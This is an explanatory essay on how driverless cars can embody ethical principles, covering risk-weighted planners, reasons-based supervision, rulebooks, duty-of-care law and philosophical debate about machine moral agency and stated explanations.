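In an invented example, a car can pass a cyclist closely, or pass widely by moving towards an oncoming car. A close pass has a 2% chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.5, which gives a risk of 0.010. A wide pass cuts that chance to 0.4%, but adds a 2% chance of a head-on collision, with a harm of 0.3 each to the passenger and the oncoming driver. The table gives the risks in thousandths. Nobody has broken a rule. The worst possible harm is 0.5 for either pass, so $J_M$ makes no difference.

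| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to cyclist | 10 | 2 |
| Risk to passenger | 0 | 6 |
| Risk to oncoming driver | 0 | 6 |
| Average risk | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| Average difference | 6.67 | 2.67 |
| Cost if equality has weight 1 | 10.00 | **7.33** |
| Cost if equality has weight 0.2 | **4.67** | 5.20 |

If the weight on average risk is fixed at 1, the car passes the cyclist widely when equality has a weight above one third, and closely when it has less. A maximum acceptable risk of 8 thousandths would rule out the close pass whatever the weights. A maximum of 5 thousandths would rule out both passes, and the car would have to wait behind the cyclist if that was safe enough.

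Responsibility can also change the choice. At an equality weight of 0.5, the wide pass wins with a score of 6.00 against 6.67 for the close pass. If the cyclist is riding illegally without lights and the planner discounts the risk to him by half, the close pass wins with 5.00 against 5.67. This assumes that the planner divides the deduction by the number of people, as it does for the average. Geisslinger and colleagues print the deduction without that division, and their formula, taken literally, could reward the car for endangering a rule-breaker, which they say they want to avoid. Even with the division, the discount has the same unequal effect in a city like Austin as the voting program's weight for illegal crossing. The researchers admit that their software could not tell a careless pedestrian from one running for his life.

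The power $\gamma$ acts as another weight, so giving every principle the same weight doesn't give them the same influence. If slowing down reduced the worst harm from 0.5 to 0.4, the cost would fall by 100 thousandths with $\gamma=1$, far more than anything else in the table could change it. With $\gamma=10$, it would fall by about 0.9 thousandths.

Geisslinger and colleagues nonetheless used equal weights when they ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the risk to its own car and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, they found that the ethical planner put pedestrians and cyclists at much lower risk than the selfish one did, and the car's occupants at slightly higher risk.

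This is good evidence that the principles move risk in the intended direction, but the researchers measured risk with the same model that the planner used to minimise it. The simulated crashes are a more independent test, and in them the total harm to people outside the car was similar for the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They did not test the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

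### Responding to people's reasons

A group at Delft University of Technology starts from people's reasons instead of risk. It draws on the idea of meaningful human control, from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. A car that crawls behind a cyclist for miles, when both the cyclist and the passenger would like it to pass, fails at tracking. It also fails at tracing if nobody at the company or in the car understood that it would behave this way.

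Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, turned tracking into numbers for this situation. Their software gives the car's behaviour a score from 0 to 1 on behalf of three people. The policymaker's score is 1 while the car keeps to its own side of the road, and drops as it crosses the centre line. The cyclist's score drops when the car comes within 8 metres, and drops further if it stays there for more than 5 seconds. The driver's score drops once the car has spent more than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist:

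$$R_{\text{driver}}=e^{-0.2\,(t-10)}\quad\text{for } t>10$$

If any score falls below 0.7, the supervising software requests a new path from the planner. For the driver, that happens after just under 12 seconds of close following.

In the simulation, a car without the supervisor followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The planner then relaxed its penalty for entering the other lane, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dropped during the manoeuvre and recovered afterwards.

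A single simulated overtake can show that the mechanism works, but not that it finds the right answer. The driver's impatience triggered the overtake, much as impatience might lead drivers to take over from a car that waits behind cyclists. Oncoming drivers have no score. By the researchers' formula, a car that leaves a metre and a half of space scores only about 0.27 for the cyclist's safety, so even a considerate overtake fails the test while the car is passing. The supervisor can detect that somebody has a reason to object, but it cannot determine whose reason should prevail. Suryana and colleagues leave that to future work. A follow-up, *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025), uses people's reasons to evaluate the possible paths.

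To find out which reasons matter, the Delft group also interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, most of them academics. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, sorted the experts' answers into 13 kinds of reason, such as safety, obeying the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local custom. The experts also watched a video in which an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids crossing into it.

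Only one expert, a specialist in the legal aspects of automated vehicles, said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several said it should overtake, because following would disrupt traffic, make the cyclist uncomfortable or frustrate the passenger. They treated safety as non-negotiable but thought other reasons could outweigh the traffic rule. However, the interviewers had asked what the car would do, and some experts volunteered what it should do, so these answers don't show how opinion was divided across the whole group.

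The experts' agreement about safety also doesn't settle whether the car should overtake the cyclist. One cited safety as a reason to stay behind, since overtaking is risky, while another cited it as a reason to overtake, since a slow car disrupts the traffic behind it. An engineer who writes "safety first" into the software still has to decide which of these risks is greater.

### Written principles in training

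The Munich and Delft methods apply their principles while the car is driving. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, apply them during training instead. They use reinforcement learning, with a reward for progress, speed and smoothness and penalties for crashing or leaving the road. It also has a separate cost $C$, made up of the Munich planner's average, equality and worst-off terms. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

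$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t C_t\Big]\le\eta$$

where $R_t$ is now the reward, $\gamma$ again discounts the future, and $\eta$ is a limit that the researchers choose. When the cost exceeds the limit, the training program penalises it more heavily. Dangerous moments are rare, so the program also replays them more often than ordinary ones.

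Li and Okhrin trained the network in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded, and tested it on 75 others. They also trained a selfish version, whose cost counted only the risk to its own car, and a standard version with no risk cost. With the strictest limit, the average risks were:

| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish | 0.099 | 0.041 |
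| Ethical | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The ethical version reduced the risk to others by 82% compared with the standard one, but the selfish version reduced it by 75%. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering collision risk at all, and only a little from considering the risk to other people. A car that avoids crashes to protect itself also protects whoever it would have hit.

Li and Okhrin conclude that consideration for others protects the car as well. The table supports this except at the loosest limit, where the selfish car had the lower risk to itself (0.025 against 0.031). The results also varied a lot between scenes.

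In one test scene with traffic queued in the oncoming lane, the ethical version stayed behind a cyclist, while the standard version tried to squeeze past. The Delft car overtook its cyclist, but it did not face a queue of oncoming cars.

Training on principles gives a weaker guarantee than applying them on the road. The limit $\eta$ applies to the expected cost, averaged over many drives, so a policy can meet it and still occasionally expose one person to a large risk. The Munich planner checks every path against its maximum before the car takes it, while Li and Okhrin's design has no such check once the network is trained.

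### What the law already requires

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, thinks society has already settled most of these questions. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) traces his proposal to Ford's policy of always following the law. That policy led him and colleagues at Ford to ask whether it should apply to automated driving. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) gives their answer, which is that it should, provided "the law" means more than the traffic code.

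Every driver in the United States has a legal duty of care to act reasonably towards other road users. The law also recognises necessity as a defence for breaking a traffic rule to prevent a greater harm. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), for example, a court said that drivers may leave their lane when it is prudent, such as to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

From this, D'Amato and colleagues derive principles in order of priority. The car must meet its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another. It may break the traffic code only to avoid an imminent collision it cannot avoid legally. Otherwise it must obey explicit rules, and where a rule calls for judgement, it may favour mobility if the risk is reasonable.

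Engineers program this by defining zones around the car. The duty-of-care zone extends to the smallest distance from other people that counts as reasonable for the car's speed and the road surface. The car must never plan a path that brings anyone into this zone. The collision zone lies inside it and is little more than the car's outline plus a margin for sensor error. If someone is about to enter the collision zone, the car may break a traffic rule to avoid them.

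Suppose a car is on a road with a double yellow line when a pedestrian steps out too close for it to stop. The car should cross the line if the other lane is empty. If there is oncoming traffic, it should stay in its lane, brake as hard as it can and use any room in the lane to steer away from the pedestrian. It doesn't compare the likely injuries, so it responds the same way whether there is one pedestrian or five.

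Gerdes defends this by asking why the car should harm someone who was obeying the law and had no part in the danger, and he adds that nobody can predict a crash's outcome well enough to make utilitarian calculations in an instant. This seems right for a head-on collision, and it would reassure people who worry about cars that weigh their lives. It is much less convincing when the harms are very unequal. The rule forbids the car to bring the oncoming driver into the duty-of-care zone, even if the two cars would probably miss each other. If the rule is applied strictly, the car must hit the pedestrian to spare the driver a near miss. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that too large a zone can rule out ways of avoiding a collision, so the zone's size matters a great deal.

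The principles also lead to an unpopular answer in the Delft group's cyclist case. Because no collision is imminent, the car has to stay behind the cyclist where the law forbids crossing the double yellow line. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict compliance may reduce mobility, and suggest that developers ask regulators to change bad rules instead of choosing which rules to follow. Gerdes also rejects the idea that a car should speed because human drivers do. His position is far from Elluswamy's, since Tesla's method starts from what drivers do.

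However, the law leaves some of the numbers open. A statute may require a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, but an engineer has to turn that into metres. Gerdes offers a simple model for this in *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*. He says it leaves developers some freedom to differ. Cars from different manufacturers may therefore still give a cyclist different amounts of room.

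### Rules in order of priority

Applying Gerdes's principles requires a way to tell a computer that one rule matters more than another. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed one at the driverless-car company nuTonomy and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that measures how badly a path violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above 45 km/h, and a rule against harming people might measure the energy that a collision transfers to their bodies. If the rules have a strict order, the car compares paths by the most important rule and uses the next one only to break a tie.

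This suits Elluswamy's puddle example. The engineer can rank avoiding collisions first, avoiding puddles second and lane-keeping third, instead of writing another rule for when puddle avoidance and lane-keeping conflict. The car will then go round the puddle when the other lane is clear and drive through it when a car is coming. A learned system helps with the hard part, which is recognising the puddle and seeing whether the other lane is clear.

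The order can matter a great deal. In one nuTonomy experiment, the planning software registered two cars as suddenly appearing about 12 metres away and moving slowly towards the nuTonomy car, one of them on the wrong side of the road. The nuTonomy car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the software planned to swerve into the opposite lane and hit the car there, because that gave it more room to brake. When collisions that would be its own fault ranked above those caused by others, it planned to stay in its lane and hit the car that was on the wrong side. The researchers presumably find the second plan more defensible, although it accepts a faster impact to avoid blame.

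A strict order would also keep the car parked if its top rule measured the probability of a collision, because driving always carries some risk and no amount of progress could make up for it. To drive at all, the car has to treat risks below some threshold as zero. Someone must choose that threshold, which is the same decision as setting the Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk.

### Who sets the numbers

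Geisslinger and colleagues want a "social consensus" to settle the weights and the maximum acceptable risk, starting with studies of what users prefer. They think these settings might differ between countries or even individuals. Letting individuals choose looks like a mistake, because the people Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed preferred to buy cars that protected their passengers. In the example above, a passenger could set the equality weight below one third and transfer all the risk to the cyclist, who would have no say in it.

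Censi and colleagues say that regulators, not engineers, should choose the priorities that concern safety and liability, through national or even global regulations that follow public debate. This seems the better answer, although regulators would have to be much more precise than they usually are. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) lists terms in its own decision model that involve value judgements and still need a technical definition. But a regulator can at least require an equality weight of one half and test what happens, which no one can do with a network that learned its priorities from drivers.

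### When the prediction is wrong

Written principles can lead to the wrong choice when the estimates they are applied to are wrong. Suppose the network in the cyclist example puts the chance of hitting the cyclist in a close pass at 0.5% when it is really 2%. The estimated risk drops from 10 thousandths to 2.5. With every weight at 1, the close pass now scores lower than the wide one (2.50 against 7.33), so the car passes closely. The maximum of 8 thousandths doesn't prevent this, because the planner compares it with the estimated risk and not with the true risk of 10 thousandths. If the network made this mistake more often for one group of people, the equality principle would equalise the estimates and leave that group in more danger.

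The Munich planner allows for uncertainty about where people will go, but not for errors in detecting them. In a later paper, *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023), Li and Okhrin try to improve the planner with better predictions, but they assume that the car detects everyone reliably. To calculate the risk to pedestrians and cyclists, they use the paths that those people actually took, with some random error added, so their results don't show how well the method works when it has to predict a cyclist's next move.

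Censi and colleagues say that a car can learn some lower-ranked rules from data "without ever compromising safety", even if someone has tampered with the data. This holds for the learned rules because the safety rules outrank them, but the ranking doesn't help if a network fails to detect a pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues partly address this problem by requiring the car to assume that a hazard is still there if its sensors fail while a collision is imminent. This helps when the car can detect the failure, but not when the network is confidently wrong.

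End-to-end driving makes this harder because a network that outputs only steering and acceleration provides no candidate paths to compare and no predictions of what other people will do. Its makers can train it to propose several paths, as in DriveDPO, but they also need a separate system to estimate the risks. They must then decide what the car should do when the network and the risk system disagree.

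### What the principles leave out

The Munich principles apply to any situation in which the software can estimate risks, including many that no engineer foresaw. But they cover only physical harm. Like the reward formula that replaced human examples, they give the car no reason to stop for a pedestrian waiting on the kerb. A car that follows a cyclist closely for a minute may frighten him yet have a low risk score throughout.

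A rulebook can cover such cases if somebody writes the rules. NuTonomy's cars used about 15, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. That number is manageable, and perhaps lower than one would expect from Elluswamy's argument. But every rule needs a way to measure violations and a place in the priority order, and the experts in the Delft study did not rank their reasons the same way in every situation.

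When the written rules allow more than one action, the car uses learned rules to choose. Censi and colleagues suggest using data to learn the minimum distance a car should keep from obstacles, so that it fits in with local driving. This is sensible for parked vans. But if engineers did the same for yielding and wrote no yielding rule themselves, a car in Austin would avoid hitting anyone but would learn whom to stop for from the city's drivers.

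## Whether learned behaviour amounts to moral judgement

A car can learn to wait for pedestrians from recordings, raters' feedback or a reward formula, and to a bystander its behaviour may look just like a considerate driver's. Many philosophers deny that such a car judges that it ought to wait. Their best-known argument predates modern machine learning and rests on a claim about what rules can do.

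### The argument from rules

1. Nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules.
2. A machine can only follow rules that people have written for it.
3. Therefore no machine can exercise moral judgement.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used a version of this argument against autonomous weapons in 2015. The legal scholar John Danaher set out their argument in steps and criticised it that year in *Should We Stop Killer Robots?*, a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

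The first premise has a long history. Aristotle thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part" and that judgement depends on perception, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*. In 1979 John McDowell added that however subtle a moral code is, there will be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further, holding that people can find the right answer to a moral question without any general principles, a view called particularism.

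A rule that cars must pass cyclists at a distance of at least a metre and a half is too strict when a cyclist has pulled onto the verge and is waving the car past, and too lax when a small child is wobbling along behind a parent. An engineer can add both exceptions, but the one for the child will need its own exception for when an ambulance is stuck behind the car. The roughly 200 rules that nuTonomy's engineers thought would cover Massachusetts might capture the state's law without capturing what a thoughtful driver does.

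Machine learning casts doubt on the second premise. Danaher points out that a programmer can have a machine work out its own principles from a large set of sample cases. The programmer of an end-to-end driving network writes instructions for adjusting the network's parameters and no instructions about cyclists.

Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics*, hold that a trained network still follows rules, since all it does is arithmetic, and that learning therefore produces the same result as programming, which is mechanical behaviour according to a code. But this uses "rule" in a different sense from McDowell, who was writing about principles that a person could state and apply. A formula with billions of adjustable numbers is not such a principle. If the first premise covers every possible calculation, it needs a new defence, because some calculation might match a wise person's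 verdicts even if every code short enough to write down fails. Danaher mentions emulating a human brain as another way to avoid the problem. He finds it plausible that nobody can codify morality but isn't certain.

The argument therefore fails as a proof that machines can't judge. That leaves open whether any particular network does.

### A network trained on moral cases

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested the idea by building such networks. The one he described in 2013 classifies short descriptions of cases in which Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. Each case also includes one of six motives, one of eight consequences, or both. The network receives the case one phrase at a time, and its 24 internal units pass their values to a simple working memory, so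 the earlier phrases affect how it processes each new one. Guarini trained it to output 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible.

He used 59 cases for training and another 267 for testing. The network learned much better when he also gave it verdicts on the incomplete cases. For example, it would learn a verdict for "Jill kills Jack" and then another for the same description with self-defence added.

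Nobody told the network which cases resembled one another, but it arranged them by similarity anyway. The values of its 24 units place every case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, and permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the direction in which the points varied most. One case was harder to place. Guarini had trained the network to treat killing someone to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, but allowing someone to die for the same reason as permissible. He argues that the killing case can nonetheless count as closer to the permissible group, if one measures closeness by

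$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

where $x$ is the case, $\mu$ is the centre of a group and $\Sigma$ describes how widely the group is spread in each direction. Suppose a case lies 3 units from the centres of two groups. If one group typically spreads 3 units in that direction and the other only 1, the distances are 1 and 3, and the case fits better with the looser group. This gives a possible account of how an analogy can persuade someone to reconsider a verdict, even when no exceptionless rule connects the two cases.

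However, Guarini found that what he calls contributory standards best described the network's behaviour. Under these standards, killing always counts against an act and self-defence always counts in its favour, although how much each counts can depend on the rest of the case. This result does not support Dancy's particularism, and it shows that a network can acquire something like principles without anyone writing them in. An earlier article, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, had already used such networks to raise doubts about learning morality with no principles at all.

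This is a useful result, but a car's task is much harder. Guarini's descriptions already stated the morally relevant details, such as "kills" and the agent's motive, and he supplied the verdicts. A driving network has to pick out what matters from video, and the recordings show what drivers did but include no verdicts. Guarini's network also classified finished cases, whereas a car has to act before it knows whether a cyclist will wobble.

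### Virtue by practice

Aristotle's ethics also contains the best argument for learned morality. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people become just by doing just acts, much as they become builders by building. For example, children share their toys because a parent makes them, long before they can say why they should. If people acquire good character through habit, then learning by repetition seems a poor reason to dismiss a car's conduct.

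Aristotle added that building badly makes people bad builders. The drivers in Austin who failed to yield had practised driving for years. A learner therefore needs a teacher who can tell good practice from bad. Filters, raters and reward formulas fill that role for a car.

Aristotle distinguished doing a just act from acting justly. A person can do the first without the second, just as someone can write a grammatical sentence by accident or from dictation without knowing grammar. To act justly, a person must know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake, and do it from a settled character. A good upbringing helps a child meet these conditions, partly by changing what the child enjoys and finds painful. A child who first shared because they were told to may come to share because another child is sad.

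Imitation training has no obvious equivalent of that last step. However many examples the network has seen, the loss falls when its output moves closer to the recorded action. The network might come to represent something like "this person could get hurt" because doing so helps to predict braking. It would then have learned the representation for the sake of the prediction, which reverses the order Aristotle had in mind. The analogy with habit supports learning as a route to reliable good conduct, but gives much less support to the idea that conduct learned this way is virtue.

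### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues also give an argument that does not depend on rules. They imagine a sociopath who joins the army when his country is defending itself from invasion. He obeys every law of war and kills only legitimate targets, but he never sees the harm he does as a reason against doing it. They expect most people to find it wrong to send such a man to war, and they think an autonomous weapon is like him.

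A driverless car can slow down for a cyclist without treating the cyclist's possible injury as a reason to do so. Purves and colleagues saw that their objection to autonomous weapons therefore seems to apply to driverless cars too. They answered that people build cars for peaceful purposes, and that cars will make lethal decisions only rarely, whereas weapons will make them all the time. Dombrovszki (2021) reports and disputes both answers in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Purves and colleagues were not greatly worried about their answers failing. In that case, they wrote, we ought to "meet a high bar" before deploying any machine that makes morally serious decisions, and perhaps no autonomous system could meet it.

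Dombrovszki objects that the argument from rarity needs a numerical limit if a few lethal decisions are acceptable and many are not. Another difficulty is that, although crash dilemmas are rare, cars shift small risks between people on every trip. If acting for the right reasons matters whenever a life is at stake, it is hard to see why it should matter only when the risk is large.

A better defence of cars starts by separating the kinds of mistake a driver can make. Purves and colleagues distinguish empirical mistakes, such as not seeing the cyclist, practical mistakes, such as braking too late, and moral mistakes, such as thinking that the cyclist's safety matters less than a few seconds' delay. They accept that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Danaher illustrates the trade-off with a soldier who judges well but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine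 that cannot act for moral reasons but picks the wrong target only 5% of the time. It would be strange to prefer the soldier. Purves and colleagues treat a machine's inability to act for the right reasons as a strong objection, but one that other considerations can outweigh.

Human drivers don't always act for the right reasons either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a machine that can't act for the wrong reasons is preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. A car can't tailgate out of anger or show off. But if contempt makes some drivers less willing to stop for homeless people, a car that copies those drivers will be no safer, even though it feels no contempt.

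### Standing behind a judgement

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, objects to the idea that a machine could supply moral judgement. He imagines Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma. If Adam lets his father die, Zack's organs will save three people. Adam consults a phone app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, follows its advice and sleeps soundly. Sparrow contrasts him with Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, and Charles, who lets a garage diagnose a fault in his car. Brian and Charles are being sensible, but Adam seems shallow, even if the app gives exactly the advice that a panel of experts would.

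Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to explain the difference. Anyone competent could do Brian's sum for him, but Adam must make his own decision, and any remorse he feels later will be for what he did. Moral advice also depends on who gives it. Someone who has faced a similar choice can speak with an authority that a glib person using the same words lacks. Machines have no lives that could give their words this authority, and no faces or bodies that would let others distinguish real remorse from a show of it. Sparrow concludes that training on a collection of ethical claims is a "non-starter", and that people do all the ethics involved in AI, including on the roads.

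This is persuasive about Adam but less so about faces and bodies, since a person whose illness has left them unable to move or speak may still feel remorse. Most of what a car does is also unlike Adam's dilemma. Passing a cyclist doesn't involve giving her advice, and the room she is owed doesn't depend on the driver's life history. Sparrow accepts that designers can make machines that do better or worse at goals set in advance, and that machines can show people more or less respect. His argument is therefore compatible with a car that reliably gives cyclists enough room, though not with treating the car as the one who decided how much room they deserve.

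### Feeling, and the choice of ends

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that machines cannot be moral agents because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She adapts the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. A moral zombie would give to charity and apologise for its mistakes, but nothing would matter to it. Véliz argues that it could not understand what it means to hurt someone, because that requires having felt pain. "Entities that do not feel cannot value", she writes, and without values of their own they cannot act for moral reasons. She merges two of Moor's categories because she thinks any machine that could identify ethical problems and respond to them properly would also have to be conscious.

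Her example is a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. She says the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot to help, only an instruction. The robot has no desire to relieve the ache and no idea what an ache is like. Similarly, a driverless car cannot refuse to take its owner to work because it would rather see the countryside.

Véliz adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons. This was a fair description in 2021, but it fits today's language models less well, since they often change their answers when someone points out a relevant consideration. She could reply that a model can change its answer without feeling the force of the reason. That reply depends on sentience, as much of her case does, and no test of a car's driving could settle whether it feels anything.

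She also argues that algorithms use stand-ins for moral reasons, and that these eventually lead to different actions than the reasons would. For example, a machine programmed never to make people cry would not vaccinate children. A learned system can fail in the same way, as with the car that brakes because branches are shaking. Engineers can use tests to investigate whether a particular car relies on such a stand-in.

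She also answers people who think that acting like a moral agent is enough to be one by arguing that calling algorithms moral agents would let their makers escape responsibility. That is a good reason to be careful with the term, but it has no bearing on whether the term is accurate.

Génova and colleagues distinguish learning by objective, as when a program discovers how to win at noughts and crosses, from learning by imitation, as when a program copies chess grandmasters without needing to know what winning is. Imitation also has an objective, which is to match the chosen experts. In both cases a person picks the goal before training starts, and Génova and colleagues believe that reasoning about which goals are worth having is the core of ethics. Even a survey of moral opinions requires such a choice. If researchers think they should leave sadists out of the sample, they must already have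 some idea of what is good.

Researchers chose all the reward formulas and weights in driving software, which supports the view that the software doesn't choose its own ends. But people don't choose their ends from nothing either, and society doesn't expect bus drivers to work out for themselves whether pedestrians matter. Génova and colleagues accept that robots may be able to learn to do the right thing and consider this important, but they object to calling it ethics. If the people who build and regulate cars debate the ends properly, a car might serve those ends well without having chosen them.

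### Judging a driver by conduct

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen offered a way to describe such a car in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. As Génova and colleagues summarise it, machines vary in their autonomy and their sensitivity to values. The lowest level is operational morality, where the designers have settled everything important in advance, and the highest is full moral agency. Functional morality covers the many degrees in between, where the machine itself can assess and respond to some morally important features of its situation. Regardless of its internal workings, a car that gives a wobbling child more room than a steady adult would have some functional morality.

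Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, has compared this with hiring a driver, where an employer looks at how the person drives and does not examine their brain. Licensing works in the same way. Véliz cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligent people can lack moral understanding, but a psychopath who drives carefully can keep a licence because driving examiners do not test for remorse.

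The comparison with an employer assessing a driver is helpful but incomplete, because good conduct during a test drive is weaker evidence about a car than about a person. The employer can assume that a human applicant who stops for a woman with a pram will also stop for a man in a wheelchair or a child dressed as a ghost. We can't assume the same of a trained network, which may have learned to stop for prams rather than for people.

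Motives matter to other road users because they help predict how a driver will behave when circumstances change. A driver who waits behind a cyclist out of concern for her and one who waits to protect his paintwork give her the same protection today. But she has reason to prefer the first, because he will probably still wait when he is driving an old van whose paintwork doesn't matter to him.

Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, argues that people learn from moral examples because they share a form of life that machines are unlikely to acquire. He suggests that artificial agents without full moral judgement may still be feasible in restricted areas of public morality where sensitivity plays a smaller part. Driving looks like a good candidate because road users are mostly strangers who owe one another much the same things, and the law already spells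 out many of these duties.

Some situations fall outside that area, however. Suppose a man stands in front of a driverless car to trap and threaten the passenger. A car that never moves towards a pedestrian will keep her there. A human driver would recognise the threat and might edge forward or reverse away, but would know to respond differently if the man had collapsed in front of the car. Engineers can prepare the car for this case, or have it call a person for help, but they can't list every such case beforehand.

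Acceptable conduct is enough for most driving, provided it remains acceptable when the situation changes. Moral judgement is still needed, but it can come from the people who set the car's goals, check its behaviour and respond when it requests help.

### What would count as evidence

If conduct is the standard, a high average score isn't enough, because a car can earn one on ordinary roads for the wrong reasons. Better evidence would come from changing one feature of a scene at a time. Let $a(s)$ be some measure of what the car does in scene $s$, such as the room it leaves or whether it stops, and let $s_f$ be the same scene with only feature $f$ changed. The average effect of the feature is

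$$\Delta_f=\mathbb{E}\big[a(s_f)-a(s)\big]$$

$\Delta_f$ should be large and in the right direction for features that should matter, such as ice on the road or a wobbling cyclist, and close to zero for those that shouldn't, such as a pedestrian's skin colour or the price of their clothes.

A simulator makes this practical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in yielding as large as the one between light-skinned and darker-skinned pedestrians in Austin, a tester would need roughly 2,500 encounters with pedestrians of each group. Collecting that many on the street would take a long time, but a simulator could easily run them, and pairing scenes that differ only in the pedestrian's skin tone would reduce the number needed. The simulated pedestrians would have to look realistic enough for the network to treat them as it treats real ones.

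Testers can use the same method to separate self-protection from concern for others, which are often mixed together in recordings. They could replace an oncoming lorry with a bicycle and see whether the car still waits.

Testers would also need situations absent from training. For example, they could remove every horse rider from the training data, then see whether the car gives a horse and rider room because they are vulnerable and might move suddenly. Success in many such cases would suggest that the network has learned something broader than a list of things to avoid.

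Someone still has to decide which features matter, and this can be difficult. A pedestrian's age should not affect how much their life counts, but it is a good reason to slow down near a child who might run into the road. A fair test would have to change the pedestrian's apparent age while keeping their likely movement the same, and people would have to agree that this was the right comparison. A hand-written planner might also pass all these tests. Passing would show that the car responds to the right features, as functional morality requires, but not that it feels or understands anything.

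### Cars that state their reasons

Moor wanted to test machines by asking for their justifications, and some driving systems now provide them. In October 2025 researchers at Nvidia published *Alpamayo-R1*, which describes a network that writes a short explanation before it produces a path. It might write that the car is slowing because a cyclist ahead is moving out to pass a parked van. Nvidia has since released a version for other developers to build on.

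The training begins with a general model that handles images and text. To teach it to explain driving, Nvidia used human and automatic labelling to add written reasons to driving recordings. For each clip, the labeller identifies the driver's decision and what in the scene accounts for it, then links the two in a sentence or so. The labeller may use only what was visible before the decision, so the explanation doesn't rely on hindsight. The model then learns to produce both the explanation and the driver's path.

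The network is then trained with reinforcement learning. A larger reasoning model grades the explanations, and the reward also depends on the quality of the path and on whether the path matches the explanation, so the reward is lower if the explanation describes a stop but the path accelerates. Nvidia reports that this stage improved the graded quality of the explanations by 45% and the agreement between explanation and path by 37%. In difficult scenes, the full system planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only a path.

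These explanations are more useful than bare steering commands. An engineer who reads that the car slowed for a cyclist can check whether there was one. But the drivers in the recordings never said why they braked. The labellers supplied a plausible reason afterwards, so the network has learned to give the reasons an observer would attribute to a driver. If a driver failed to stop because of who was waiting, a labeller would be unlikely to notice or record that reason.

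Similarly, in his October 2025 talk, Elluswamy presented text as one of several outputs that Tesla's network can produce alongside driving commands, which helps engineers see what the network has recognised in a scene. Tesla has published much less than Nvidia about how it trains these outputs.

### Whether the stated reason causes the action

An explanation can agree with an action without having caused it. For a network that writes a reason $r$ and then produces a path $a$ in scene $s$, the probability of the pair is

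$$\pi(r,a\mid s)=\pi(r\mid s)\;\pi(a\mid s,r)$$

The second term allows the reason to influence the path, but training might leave that term almost equal to $\pi(a\mid s)$. The network would then work out the path directly from the video, and the sentence would describe the path without influencing it. Nvidia's reward for agreement doesn't rule this out, because such a description can still be accurate. The 12% improvement doesn't rule it out either. Learning to write reasons may have taught the network to detect cyclists, which would improve its driving even if the sentence it writes while driving has no effect.

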